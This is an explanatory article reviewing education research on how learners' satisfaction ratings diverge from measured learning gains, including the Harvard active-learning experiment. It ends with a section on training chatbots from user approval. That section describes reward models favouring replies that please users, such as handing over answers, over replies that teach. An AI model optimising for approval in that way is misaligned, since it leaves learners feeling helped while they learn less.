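# The gap between learners' satisfaction ratings and their learning gains, and what it means for AI trained on user approval

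## What do satisfaction ratings measure, and what counts as learning?

A satisfaction rating is a learner's score for how good, useful or enjoyable a lesson, tutor or reply was. A learning gain is the change in what the learner can do without help, which researchers estimate with tests before and after teaching. The two often rise together, but in some classroom experiments students preferred the teaching they learned less from. The difference matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because students learn with them and developers train them partly on users' approval.

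Suppose a pupil does a worksheet of ten percentage problems with a chatbot that writes out the solution whenever she asks. She gets all ten right and gives the chatbot five stars. The next day her teacher sets a similar problem with different numbers and no chatbot, and she cannot start it. Her rating may have been sincere, since the chatbot was quick and she finished the worksheet, and nobody had told her what the rating was supposed to measure.

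### Four kinds of rating

Researchers who survey learners often don't distinguish between enjoyment, perceived usefulness, perceived learning, and preference for one tutor or teaching method over another.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) reviewed research on workplace training and separated how much trainees enjoyed a course from how useful they found it, as measured by questions such as "Was the training of practical value?" It pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the two measures are barely related.) Enjoyment correlated at 0.02 with tests of knowledge straight after training, usefulness at 0.26, and scales combining both at 0.14. But the usefulness figure rests on only six correlations, and Sitzmann and colleagues, in *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological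 network of trainee reactions*, later found no difference between enjoyment and usefulness in how they related to learning. It is unsettled whether usefulness ratings are a better guide to learning, but the two questions are still worth asking separately.

Surveys of AI tutors focus on usefulness but also cover ease of use. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), for example, learners and teachers responded to statements such as "I find the AI tutor easy to use." A tutor that gives the full solution on request should score well on that statement regardless of what its users learn. Other researchers collect ratings of single messages. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), students rated the helpfulness of an AI tutor's feedback. Measures of students' engagement with the feedback predicted high ratings most reliably, while most measures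 of its teaching quality were weakly or inconsistently linked to the ratings.

Perceived learning is a learner's own estimate of how much she learned. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey study, measured it with the statement "I feel like I learned a great deal in the course" and used a separate six-question scale to measure whether students found the material useful or important. A learner knows best whether she enjoyed a lesson, but she can more easily be wrong about how much she learned, because that is a claim about what she can now do, which a test can disprove.

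A choice between two options is another kind of record. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring for the GRE (an admissions test for graduate study), includes 2,028 reviews in which expert human tutors compared two AI-written lesson plans for the same student. Learners and chatbot users can make such choices too. Asking for a choice avoids the problem that some people give five stars to nearly everything. But a choice doesn't show whether either option was good or how much better the chosen one was.

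Many questionnaires add several of these together. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, computed a single "feeling of learning" score from four statements: that the student enjoyed the session, learned a great deal, found the instructor effective and wished all courses were like this one. Students answered the four so similarly that one underlying score accounted for 73% of the variation, which supports combining them. But the four aren't interchangeable, because two statements can draw similar answers and still relate differently to test scores. In workplace training, Alliger and colleagues found only a moderate average correlation, 0.34, between ratings of enjoyment and usefulness.

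*Pop Culture in the Classroom* lists a three-question satisfaction scale under "learning outcomes", beside the mark on an essay, so a reader has to check whether a result concerns satisfaction or the essay mark. Judging a product by satisfaction rather than learning can change the verdict. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), learners were more satisfied with AI feedback than with an educator's, found it clearer and more specific, and reported less mental effort, but they learned about as much from either.

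### Four kinds of test

"Learning" can also refer to several scores. A practice score is what a learner gets on exercises while help is available. The pupil's ten out of ten is a practice score, so it measures the pupil and the chatbot together.

An immediate unaided test removes the help at the end of the session. If it repeats the questions just practised, a learner can pass by remembering the answers, so researchers often use a near-transfer test, which sets new problems that need the same method. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built 8,671 pairs of mathematics problems for this purpose. A language model rewrote each original problem with different numbers or a new story but kept the solution steps the same. Macina and colleagues wanted to train an AI tutor on how much a student improves, and they used a language model as the student. After the tutoring, this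 simulated student attempted the rewritten problem with all the tutor's words hidden. In the earlier system they set out to improve, the simulated student retook the original problem with the tutor's explanation still in view. That comes close to a practice score, and a tutor could raise it by stating the answer.

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve the word "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new situations. They use "performance" for whatever a teacher can observe "during or immediately after" instruction. On this strict definition, a test given days or weeks later can measure learning, but even an unaided test at the end of the lesson measures only performance. In a 1969 experiment they review, two groups practised climbing a ladder, one with little rest and one with plenty. The group with little rest climbed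 fewer rungs during training but had caught up on a later test. A researcher who stopped measuring at the end of training would have wrongly concluded that this group had learned less.

An immediate unaided test is still far more informative than a practice score, because learners take it without help, but it cannot show what they will retain next month. Evidence of lasting learning is scarce for AI tutors. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found ten that directly measured learning in human students. One of the ten met their standard for transfer or delayed retention. They warn against reading these numbers as a failure rate, since many of the papers were about components such as simulated students and made no claim about human learning. But even among the 34 studies that reported some outcome for the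 learner or the task, only that one met the standard.

The problem the pupil attempted on the second day was both a delayed test and a near-transfer test, so she may have failed it because she understood the method on the first afternoon and forgot it overnight, or because she never understood it. A short unaided test right after the worksheet would have helped distinguish these explanations. Without a test before the worksheet, nobody can tell whether she gained anything.

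### How large is a gain?

The simplest measure is subtraction. *StudentBench* defines learning gain as the score after tutoring minus the score before, in percentage points, so a pupil who moves from 40% to 70% has gained 30 points. A pupil who starts at 80% cannot gain 30 points, however good the teaching. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake proposed dividing the gain by the room that was left for improvement, with scores written as fractions of 1:

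normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

For the pupil who moves from 40% to 70%, the normalised gain is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which means she gained half of the points still available to her. A classmate who moves from 80% to 90% also has a normalised gain of 0.5, despite gaining 10 points rather than 30.

Hake called a course's average gain high if it was above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and low below 0.3. The measure became standard in physics education, but it has faults. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) applied it to test scores from 4,551 students in 89 American science and mathematics courses. They found that it favours groups that start with high scores, which can make a course look more or less fair than it was. It also scores equal losses differently. A fall from 80% to 70% gives −0.5, while a fall from 40%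 to 30% gives about −0.17. For a learner who starts at 100%, the formula divides by zero. Macina and colleagues avoid the uneven scoring of losses by using plain subtraction whenever the score fails to rise.

The other common unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores in a group vary. If test marks have an SD of 20 points and one teaching method raises the average by 5 points more than another, the effect is 0.25 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare results from different tests, but it makes the same 5-point difference a larger effect in a class whose marks are closer together. Readers also need to know which SD a study used. *StudentBench* set its margin for calling two kinds of tutoring equivalent at 0.25 SD, using the SD of learning gains rather than raw scores.

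Ratings also vary, so effects on them can be expressed in standard deviations (SD) too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an effect of −0.11 SD on end-of-term course evaluations. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.31 to 0.10. Learning improved in the trial, but there was no detectable change in satisfaction because the interval includes zero, though a small change in either direction remains possible.

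### Comparing the same learner under two methods

In a crossover trial, each learner gets both teaching methods in random order. Boedeker and colleagues ran one with 146 second-year medical students. On the first day, one group had a lecture on hypertension while the other worked through the same cases in small teams. On the second day, the groups swapped methods and studied how to read an electrocardiogram. At the end of each session, the students filled in the survey before taking a 12-question test, so their marks could not affect their ratings.

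In this design, each student learns under both methods, so differences in students' ability and in how generously they rate largely cancel. But something learned under the first method may help under the second, which is partly why Boedeker and colleagues used two unrelated topics.

The students scored 0.27 SD higher on the test after the team sessions than after the lectures. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a student from the middle of the lecture group to about its 61st percentile. Their feeling of learning was also higher, by 0.56 SD, so in this trial the method with the higher ratings also had the higher test scores. The larger figure for feeling of learning doesn't show that students overestimated their learning by a factor of two, because it is measured against the spread of their opinions, while the test figure is measured against the spread of their marks.

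### Which correlation?

Even if a study finds that ratings and learning gains correlate positively, the higher-rated tutor may still be the worse teacher. In an invented example, four pupils each rate a tutor out of five and take a test before and after the tutoring. The guided tutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds the full solution.

| Tutor | Pupil | Rating | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
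| Answer-giving | A | 4 | 2 |
| Answer-giving | B | 5 | 4 |
| Guided | C | 2 | 6 |
| Guided | D | 3 | 8 |

With either tutor, the pupil who gave one more star gained two more points. But the answer-giving tutor has a higher mean rating than the guided tutor (4.5 stars versus 2.5) and a lower mean gain (3 points versus 7). Across all four pupils, the correlation between rating and gain is −0.6. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

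Which correlation is relevant depends on the decision. A teacher whose whole class uses the guided tutor could take a low rating as a hint that a pupil is struggling, so the within-tutor correlation is relevant. A school choosing which of the two tutors to buy needs the between-tutor comparison, which requires data from users of both. The distinction also matters when interpreting published claims. The physicist Louis Deslauriers, speaking about a crossover experiment in a physics course, told Harvard that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". He was describing a difference between lectures and active classes, which does not by itself show that, within one lecture, the students who felt they had learned most had learned least.

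### From approval to training

Developers of chatbots collect approval signals, which are records of what users like, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, or a choice between two replies to the same question. They use judgements of this kind to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would like a given reply. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because it compares replies, the between-tutor pattern in the table would matter most. Macina and colleagues warn that when the reward depends on one reply at a time, it favours immediate helpfulness and penalises a tutor's question that helps only several turns later.

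## Do students rate the more effective teaching lower?

Sometimes they do. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared lectures in introductory physics at Harvard with active learning, in which students spend part of the class working on problems. Students scored higher on tests after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. In other studies, students liked the more effective teaching about as much as the alternative, or more.

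### The Harvard experiment

The experiment ran twice, in a spring course with 65 students and an autumn course with 92. Eight of the 157 students opted out or did not finish, leaving 149. The courses covered mechanics in two 90-minute classes a week. For eleven weeks the regular instructor lectured, with demonstrations and an occasional quiz. In the twelfth week, the researchers randomly divided each course into two groups and sent them to separate rooms, with instructors they had not met.

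The first class covered static equilibrium, in which objects stay at rest because the forces on them balance. One group had an active class and the other had a lecture. In the second class, on fluids, the groups and instructors swapped methods. This was a crossover trial, like the medical-school one. Each instructor also taught both ways, so a gifted instructor could not account for the overall result.

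Deslauriers and colleagues kept the content the same, whereas comparisons of teaching methods often change it too. Both groups had identical slides and handouts, and the handouts contained key equations, sample problems and space for answers. The classes differed in whether students tried a problem before they saw its solution. In the lecture, the instructor solved the sample problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping, and then the instructor gave the same full solution as in the lecture. The instructor still talked for about half of the active class.

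At the end of each class, students filled in a survey and then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, which did not count towards their grade. In the survey, they rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with the four statements that Boedeker and colleagues later adapted for medical students, which covered topics from enjoyment to the instructor's effectiveness. The researchers combined the answers into a "feeling of learning" score. The main statement, "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", gave almost the same results on its own, so the finding does not depend on mixing enjoyment with perceived learning.

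After the active classes, students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test and 0.56 SD lower on the feeling of learning than after the lectures. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, active teaching would move a student in the middle of the lecture group up to about the 68th percentile on the test and down to about the 29th on the feeling of learning. The pattern was similar for both topics, and students rated the lectures higher on all four survey statements. Their view of how much they had learned was positive after both kinds of class, but less positive after the active ones.

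According to The Hechinger Report, a news organisation that covers education, the two instructors were Deslauriers and McCarty themselves. Both advocate active learning, so they may have lectured half-heartedly. But the students rated the lecturer as the more effective teacher, which would be odd if the lectures had been poor. To guard against teaching to the test, the researchers had another member of the team write the questions from a list of learning objectives without seeing the slides, and the instructors did not see the questions.

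In later interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the active classes disjointed, 14 described frustration and confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the extra effort in the active classes as a sign that they were learning poorly.

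### Do students come round to active learning?

Deslauriers and colleagues then tried to change these attitudes in a physics course that used the active method all semester. Near the start, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk about the evidence for active learning and the finding that a smooth lecture can make students overestimate what they have learned. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it. But the researchers report no comparison course without the talk, so a semester's experience of the method may have caused some or all of the change. They also did not test whether the talk improved learning.

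Letting students try active learning before explaining its benefits may work too. In *Preparation for future active learning* (2022), instructors redesigned the first two sessions of a course so that students began with active learning. These students seemed more receptive to group work than students who had first been told about the benefits of active learning. However, the instructors also moved from a lecture hall to a classroom designed for active learning, which made it easier for students to talk to one another. Students overwhelmingly predicted that active learning would work better than lectures, but they wanted someone to explain the ideas before they practised. They still doubted the step that differed between the two conditions at Harvard, trying a problem before seeing how to solve it.

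According to the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers said when the Harvard results came out that "the overall course evaluations went up" in all the Harvard courses his group had switched to active learning. Both his remark and the results can be true, although they seem to conflict. In the experiment, students compared a single unfamiliar class, which nobody had tried to persuade them to like, with a lecture that the instructor had made as smooth as possible. Students who fill in a course evaluation have had months to get used to active learning, and may have been persuaded of its value. Greg Kestin, one of the researchers, told the Gazette that he shows students the experiment's data on the first day. Any rise in evaluations would also be relative to earlier years, when students had ordinary lectures rather than specially polished ones. But Deslauriers gave no figures,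 and instructors who rebuild a course may improve it in other ways, so his remark is only weak evidence that students come to prefer active learning itself.

Henderson, Khan and Dancy (2018), in *Will my Student Evaluations Decrease if I Adopt an Active Learning Instructional Strategy?*, surveyed 431 physics instructors who had attended a workshop for new faculty and tried active learning in an introductory course. Of these, 48% thought their student evaluations had risen, 32% saw no effect and 20% thought they had fallen. According to *Recent Research in Science Teaching and Learning*, a digest of education research, instructors who used interactive methods for more than 80% of class time were more likely to report a fall. Of those who reported a fall, 40% said students felt that the instructor was not teaching. The survey recorded instructors' impressions, not the evaluations. More than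 1,300 people had attended the workshop, and those with good experiences may have been more likely to reply.

In at least one course, students were highly satisfied with the more effective teaching. Jones, Madison and Wieman (2015), in *Transforming a 4th year Modern Optics Course Using a Deliberate Practice Framework*, compared a lecture version and an active version of a specialised physics course taught by the same instructor. Students in the active version did much better on nearly identical final exam problems and reported high satisfaction.

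Students may still rate active teaching lower near the end of a course, though. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, Park and colleagues surveyed 4,257 students in 25 introductory science and engineering classes at a large public university during the last two weeks of term. Observers had recorded what instructors and students were doing in every two-minute interval of a class. In the 15 classes that the researchers counted as active, instructors lectured in 32% of the intervals and students worked in groups in 26%, compared with 77% and 3% in the other ten. In the active classes, 67.5% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in the lecture-based ones. This gap of 9.5 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the students, instructors and classes. It was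 no larger or smaller for students from minority groups that are underrepresented in science.

Students in the active classes felt they had learned less, but after similar adjustments they earned about the same grades as the others. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, students undervalued teaching that had taught them more. Grades are a rough measure in this survey, because the 25 classes had different exams and grading practices. The researchers also did not assign students to classes, and they call their analysis descriptive.

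Students also rated how well instructors facilitated the group work, meaning how clearly they explained the purpose of activities and how well they encouraged students to take part. Instructors in the active classes got slightly higher ratings, by 0.15 SD. When Park and colleagues compared students who had given their instructors equal ratings, the gap in perceived learning grew from 9.5 to about 12 points, so better facilitation in the active classes had masked about 2 points of the gap. Each extra SD in the facilitation rating went with a rise of roughly 15 points in the share of students who said they had learned a great deal. If facilitation caused that rise, instructors in the active classes would need to improve their ratings by about another two-thirds of an SD to close the remaining gap.

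The facilitation may not have caused students to rate their learning highly, because they rated both in the same survey, and a student who liked the course may have been generous about both. Instructors also rated their own facilitation, and their ratings had essentially no correlation with their students' ratings. *Reducing Student Resistance to Active Learning* (2018) analyzed 1,051 students in 18 introductory engineering courses and found that their responses to active learning were also related to how well they thought their instructor explained and facilitated it.

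### Other subjects and other students

*Problem-based Learning* also reports the pattern seen at Harvard, among 55 students in an electrical engineering course. The class alternated between lectures and problem-based learning, in which students learn a topic by working through a realistic problem. On tests before and after each of four topics, students gained twice as much from problem-based learning as from lectures, but they thought they had learned more from the lectures. Because the methods alternated in a fixed order, differences in difficulty between the topics could account for part of the result.

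By contrast, students who took the active version of an Australian research methods workshop knew more than those who took the other version, and were about as satisfied. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned seven psychology classes to two versions of the 90-minute workshop. In the active version, students took part in a short memory experiment and then analysed their class's data. In the other, the tutor described the experiment and students analysed a ready-made dataset. Afterwards, 39 students completed an online questionnaire that included a five-question quiz.

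Students in the active version averaged 3.72 on the quiz, compared with 3.43 in the other version. Their satisfaction averaged 6.68 out of 10, compared with 7.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also gave the workshop nearly equal detailed evaluations, but students in the active version were slightly more confident that they could use what they had learned.

Allen and Baughman report a difference in quiz scores of 1.07 SD, which seems very large for less than a third of a question. They list SDs of 0.32 and 0.11, but marks on this quiz are whole numbers, and whole numbers that average 3.43 must have an SD of about 0.5 or more. The listed figures therefore can't be the SDs of students' marks. If the reported averages are roughly right, the difference is at most 0.6 SD when measured against the spread of students' marks. The students also had up to 48 hours to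 answer online, so they may have used notes.

The sample was too small to show that the two versions were equally popular. The confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from about 2 points lower for the active version to 1.4 points higher, so a moderate preference in either direction would fit the data. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a workshop has to please students more to teach them more.

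In the medical-school trial by Boedeker and colleagues, the active sessions produced higher test scores and a stronger feeling of learning. The survey was nearly the same as Harvard's, so differences in the questions are unlikely to explain why the preference reversed. Like the Harvard team, the researchers used the same slides and cases in both conditions.

However, in another mismatch, the stronger students in their study gave higher ratings to a method that made no detectable difference to their test scores. Students in the upper half of the class, judged by their first-year grades, gained almost nothing from the active sessions (0.05 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The benefit was 0.43 SD larger for students in the lower half. But both halves felt they had learned more from the active sessions, by similar amounts.

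Medical students at the University of Minnesota preferred recorded lectures to worksheets. In *A Randomized Crossover Design to Assess Learning Impact and Student Preference*, Prunuske, Henn and colleagues (2015) offered first-year students two versions of online modules in a neurology course. One was a recorded lecture of 30 to 40 minutes. The other gave students recommended resources and a worksheet on which to answer questions, draw pictures or build tables. In the first year of the study, students could choose between the two, and they picked the worksheet in only 16 of 441 cases. In 11 of those, they also did the lecture.

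The next year, the researchers randomly assigned each student to two lectures and two worksheets, then let everyone choose the format of a fifth module. Only one of 58 students chose the worksheet. Students were also more likely to rate the lecture than the worksheet as essential or significantly beneficial.

On five-question tests before and after each module, students gained an average of 1.54 points from the lectures and 1.24 from the worksheets, and the difference was not statistically significant for any module. They reported spending around three hours on a worksheet module and two on a lecture module. Their preference for the lectures was therefore reasonable, as far as these tests could measure, because they learned about as much in less time. Their ratings of a worksheet's value were not associated with how much they had gained from it.

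Larger reviews do not suggest that students generally dislike the more effective method. *Effects of flipping the classroom on learning outcomes and satisfaction* (van Alten, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) pooled 114 studies of flipped classrooms, in which students study the material before class and apply it during class. Flipping improved learning slightly, by 0.36 SD on average, and barely changed satisfaction (0.05 SD). *To Flip or Not to Flip?* (Bredow and colleagues) pooled 317 studies in higher education and found that flipped classes did better than lectures on seven of eight outcomes, with gains in both learning and satisfaction. According to Tech & Learning's *New Research*, those studies covered 51,437 college students, and the same instructors taught both the flipped classes and the lectures.

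*Active learning in undergraduate classroom dental education*, a review of 93 studies, lists 76 evaluations of students' reactions, and in 66 of them students were more satisfied with active learning. But in 32 of the 93 studies, researchers measured reactions without separately measuring learning, so the results of those studies cannot show whether the more popular teaching was also more effective.

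### How far does the Harvard result generalise?

Ratings and results moved in opposite directions in only two of the six studies that compared both.

| Study | Students | Ratings of the active version | Results of the active version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deslauriers and colleagues | 149 in physics | Lower (−0.56 SD) | Higher (+0.46 SD) |
| *Problem-based Learning* | 55 in engineering | Lower | Gains twice as large |
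| Park and colleagues | 4,257 in 25 science and engineering classes | Lower (−9.5 points) | Similar grades |
| Prunuske and colleagues | 58 in medicine | Lower | No detectable difference |
| Allen and Baughman | 39 in psychology | No detectable difference | Higher |
| Boedeker and colleagues | 146 in medicine | Higher (+0.56 SD) | Higher (+0.27 SD) |

Harvard students are not typical, but it is hard to know how much that matters. Deslauriers and colleagues point out that their students averaged between 23 and 25 out of 30 on a standard test of mechanics concepts at the start of the course, similar to scores at other top universities. Harvard's best-prepared physics students also tend to take a separate honours-level course. The researchers expect the mismatch to be larger among weaker students, because perceived learning tracked test scores better among students who already knew more physics.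 But that relationship was only moderately significant in their data, and they did not test the prediction on other students. Park and colleagues' survey offers partial support from a less privileged group, half of whom were the first in their families to attend college, since it shows the lower ratings but not the higher scores.

To explain their result, Boedeker and colleagues similarly suggested that their students may have been better judges of their own learning because they had already completed a degree and a year of medical school. This explanation fits poorly with the results for the upper half of the class, who felt they had learned more from the active sessions but did not score detectably higher.

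Other differences could explain the contrast. The medical students had done team-based learning the year before, while the Harvard students had little experience with classes built around group work. The medical sessions also seem to have been less demanding. Students discussed a multiple-choice question for one or two minutes before the instructor explained the answer, whereas the Harvard students worked through whole problems they did not initially know how to solve. None of these researchers varied familiarity or difficulty while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear which mattered more. The share of class time spent on activities seems a less likely explanation, because the Harvard instructors talked for half of the active class and students still preferred the lecture.

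The Harvard students took the test straight after each class, so the results cannot show how long the advantage lasted. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that students may feel they are learning from a superstar lecturer, but "an hour later, they're not going to remember it". His experiment did not test that claim, and on Soderstrom and Bjork's strict definition it measured performance rather than learning. Evidence from later tests is mixed. The optics students still had an advantage on the final exam, but Prunuske and colleagues found no difference between the lectures and the worksheets in their students' answers on later exams, including the course final.

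Each Harvard student also experienced only one active class and one lecture, near the end of a course taught mostly through lectures. Deslauriers and colleagues doubt that novelty alone explains the low ratings, because the lecture group also lost the quizzes and questions that students were used to. They add that students would probably welcome a week of one-to-one tutoring, even if it was unfamiliar. That is a thought experiment, and students may like some unfamiliar methods and dislike others.

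Students do not always come to like a method after trying it. Park and colleagues still found the gap at the end of term, and the Minnesota students avoided the worksheets even after completing two. But since 2014 their medical school has taught the same content through group activities in a classroom, and Prunuske and colleagues report that students are more engaged and have given positive feedback.

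## Why can effective study feel like poor learning?

Learners cannot observe their own learning directly. A pupil who has just read a page on percentages can't check what she will remember on Friday, so she guesses from what she can notice now, such as how easily the page read, how quickly she finished it and how many mistakes she made. Psychologists call these signs cues, and use "fluency" to mean the ease with which someone takes in information. Asher Koriat proposed in 1997 that people infer their learning from such cues, and Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf based their experiments in *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) on his theory.

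Difficulty is often a sign of poor learning, so a pupil who finds a page baffling has probably learned little from it. But some study methods improve later recall while making the learner slower or more prone to mistakes during study. A learner who takes slowness and mistakes as signs of poor learning will underrate these methods, and may return to an easier one from which she will remember less. Deslauriers and colleagues explained the Harvard physics result this way. Their active classes and lectures differed in more than effort, though, so the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from simpler experiments.

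### Smooth delivery

*The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022) describes a 2013 experiment in which Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed students one of two videos of the same lecture. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke clearly. In the other, she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. Students who saw the smooth version believed they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but they did no better on the test.

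Students at Harvard gave higher ratings to the teaching that taught them less, whereas here the smooth delivery raised perceived learning and left actual learning about the same. This error is milder, but a college that used ratings to choose between the two versions would still be choosing based on delivery, which didn't affect how much students learned.

In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture and asked students to predict their test scores. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Witherby and Carpenter report that the pattern has held across different topics, instructors, and short and long delays before the test.

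Witherby and Carpenter thought a halting lecture might reduce learning online, where a bored student can easily do something else. In their first experiment, 112 students watched a narrated slide lecture at home on signal detection theory, which describes how people such as radar operators tell real signals from noise. Both versions used the same slides and script, but in the halting one the instructor said "um" a lot and stumbled over some words. Students predicted their score, evaluated the instructor and then answered 20 multiple-choice questions. The smooth version again raised perceived learning and the instructor's ratings without changing test scores. In a second experiment, the researchers also gave some students a video with poor picture quality, which affected neither their ratings nor their learning.

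Students do not treat every kind of ease as a sign of learning. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016), a post on Improve with Metacognition, a site about how people monitor their own thinking, argues that perceptual fluency, the ease of seeing or hearing something, is unlikely to matter in classrooms. In the many laboratory studies of perceptual fluency, the effects are often small and appear only under tightly controlled conditions, even when the differences in fluency are exaggerated. The post treats an instructor's clarity as a separate and more realistic case.

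Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, concluded that delivery can affect test performance too, the one known exception to the finding that it leaves learning unchanged. If students sometimes learn less from halting lectures, those who mark them down are partly right. Evidence from real teaching is also weaker than the laboratory evidence. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students’ Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* reports a link between fluency and ratings in an actual course, but students' liking for the course could explain it, as in Park and colleagues' survey.

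### Rereading and self-testing

Rereading a text makes it feel familiar, while trying to recall it exposes gaps. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) compared the two methods with 180 undergraduates, who studied a short passage about the sun or sea otters in four periods. One group read the passage in all four. A second read it in three and wrote down everything they could remember in the fourth. A third read it in the first and recalled it in the other three, without rereading it or learning what they had missed. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half of each group took a final recall test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

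| Group | Average number of readings | Predicted memory (1 to 7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least after a week. They forgot 52% of what they could recall at five minutes, compared with 14% for those who recalled the passage three times. Their confidence would have been justified for a test five minutes later, which suggests that they judged by what they could remember at the time. They also found the passage less interesting, rating it 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.6 among the students who mostly recalled it. Students therefore rated rereading higher when asked about learning, but would have rated self-testing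 higher if asked about enjoyment.

The recall periods lasted ten minutes and the reading periods five, so the third group spent 35 minutes on the passage and the first group 20, which could explain some of the difference. But in an earlier experiment with 120 students, Roediger and Karpicke gave both activities seven minutes. Students who read a passage twice recalled more after five minutes than those who read it once and then recalled it (81% versus 75%), but less after two days (54% versus 68%) and after a week (42% versus 56%). The researchers did not ask for predictions in that experiment. They did in the later one, but each student used only one method and so could not compare the two, and a 7-point scale cannot show by how many percentage points the students were overconfident.

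### Blocked and mixed examples

In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) had 120 undergraduates learn the styles of 12 landscape painters from six paintings each. Each painting appeared for three seconds above the artist's name. Every student used two methods. For half of the artists, the six paintings came one after another, in a block. For the other half, they were mixed with paintings by other artists. Students then took a near-transfer test, in which they chose the artist of each new painting from a list and then saw the correct answer. After the test, Kornell and Bjork asked them which method had worked better.

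In the first round of the test, students named the right artist 61% of the time when that artist's paintings had been mixed with others' during study, and 35% of the time when they had been shown together in a block. Kornell and Bjork had expected blocks to work better, because seeing an artist's paintings together should make it easier to notice what they have in common. The researchers suggest that mixing helps because it puts different artists' paintings side by side, and the test required students to tell the artists apart.

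After the test, the researchers explained the two methods and asked which had helped more. Although 78% of the students had done better with mixed paintings, 78% said blocks had been at least as good. In a second experiment, 80 students only had to say whether a new painting was by an artist they had studied. Mixing again led to better scores on paintings by those artists (77% correct versus 67%), but 64 of the 72 students with a preference chose blocks.

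Oddly, a test with feedback did not change the students' minds. When Kornell and Bjork asked 28 of them which artists had appeared in blocks, they were right about 55% of the blocked artists, roughly what they would have got by guessing. Students who could not remember how they had studied an artist could not connect their mistakes with the method. They probably judged by how the study phase had felt, and a run of similar paintings feels easy to learn from.

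Mixing isn't always better. Kornell and Bjork cite a 1956 experiment in which people remembered simple drawings better after seeing them in blocks. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues had 89 adults learn bird families from photographs and found almost identical gains, 24 percentage points with mixed photographs and 23 with blocks, although their test was very short. Even so, 68% of these learners chose blocks for future study.

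### Effort read as failure

Students might avoid a demanding method because it is demanding, even if they know it works, or because they think it does not work. To compare these explanations, Kirk-Johnson and colleagues asked learners to rate how much mental effort a method took and how much they had learned from it.

In one experiment, 80 undergraduates read two science passages for seven minutes each. They reviewed 15 facts from one passage by rereading them as complete sentences, and 15 from the other by filling in a missing word from memory, without feedback. On scales from 1 to 6, they rated self-testing as more effortful than rereading (3.24 versus 2.48) and less effective for learning (2.55 versus 3.52). They then read a third passage and chose how to review it, and 52.5% chose rereading. In a similar online experiment with 89 adults, 69% chose rereading.

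The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Students who found self-testing more effortful felt they had learned less from it, and those who felt they had learned less were less likely to choose it. Each extra point of perceived learning was associated with two to three times higher odds of choosing a method. After accounting for perceived learning, the researchers detected no separate link between effort and choice, at least when students had rated each method right after using it. When explaining their choices, 68% of the undergraduates said they had chosen a method because it was better for learning, and 19% mentioned ease.

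Some learners seem to avoid hard work simply because it is hard. When participants compared the two methods side by side at the end, effort was directly linked to choice in two of the three experiments. Another 57 students gave no ratings, and 77% of them also chose rereading, so rating the methods didn't create that preference.

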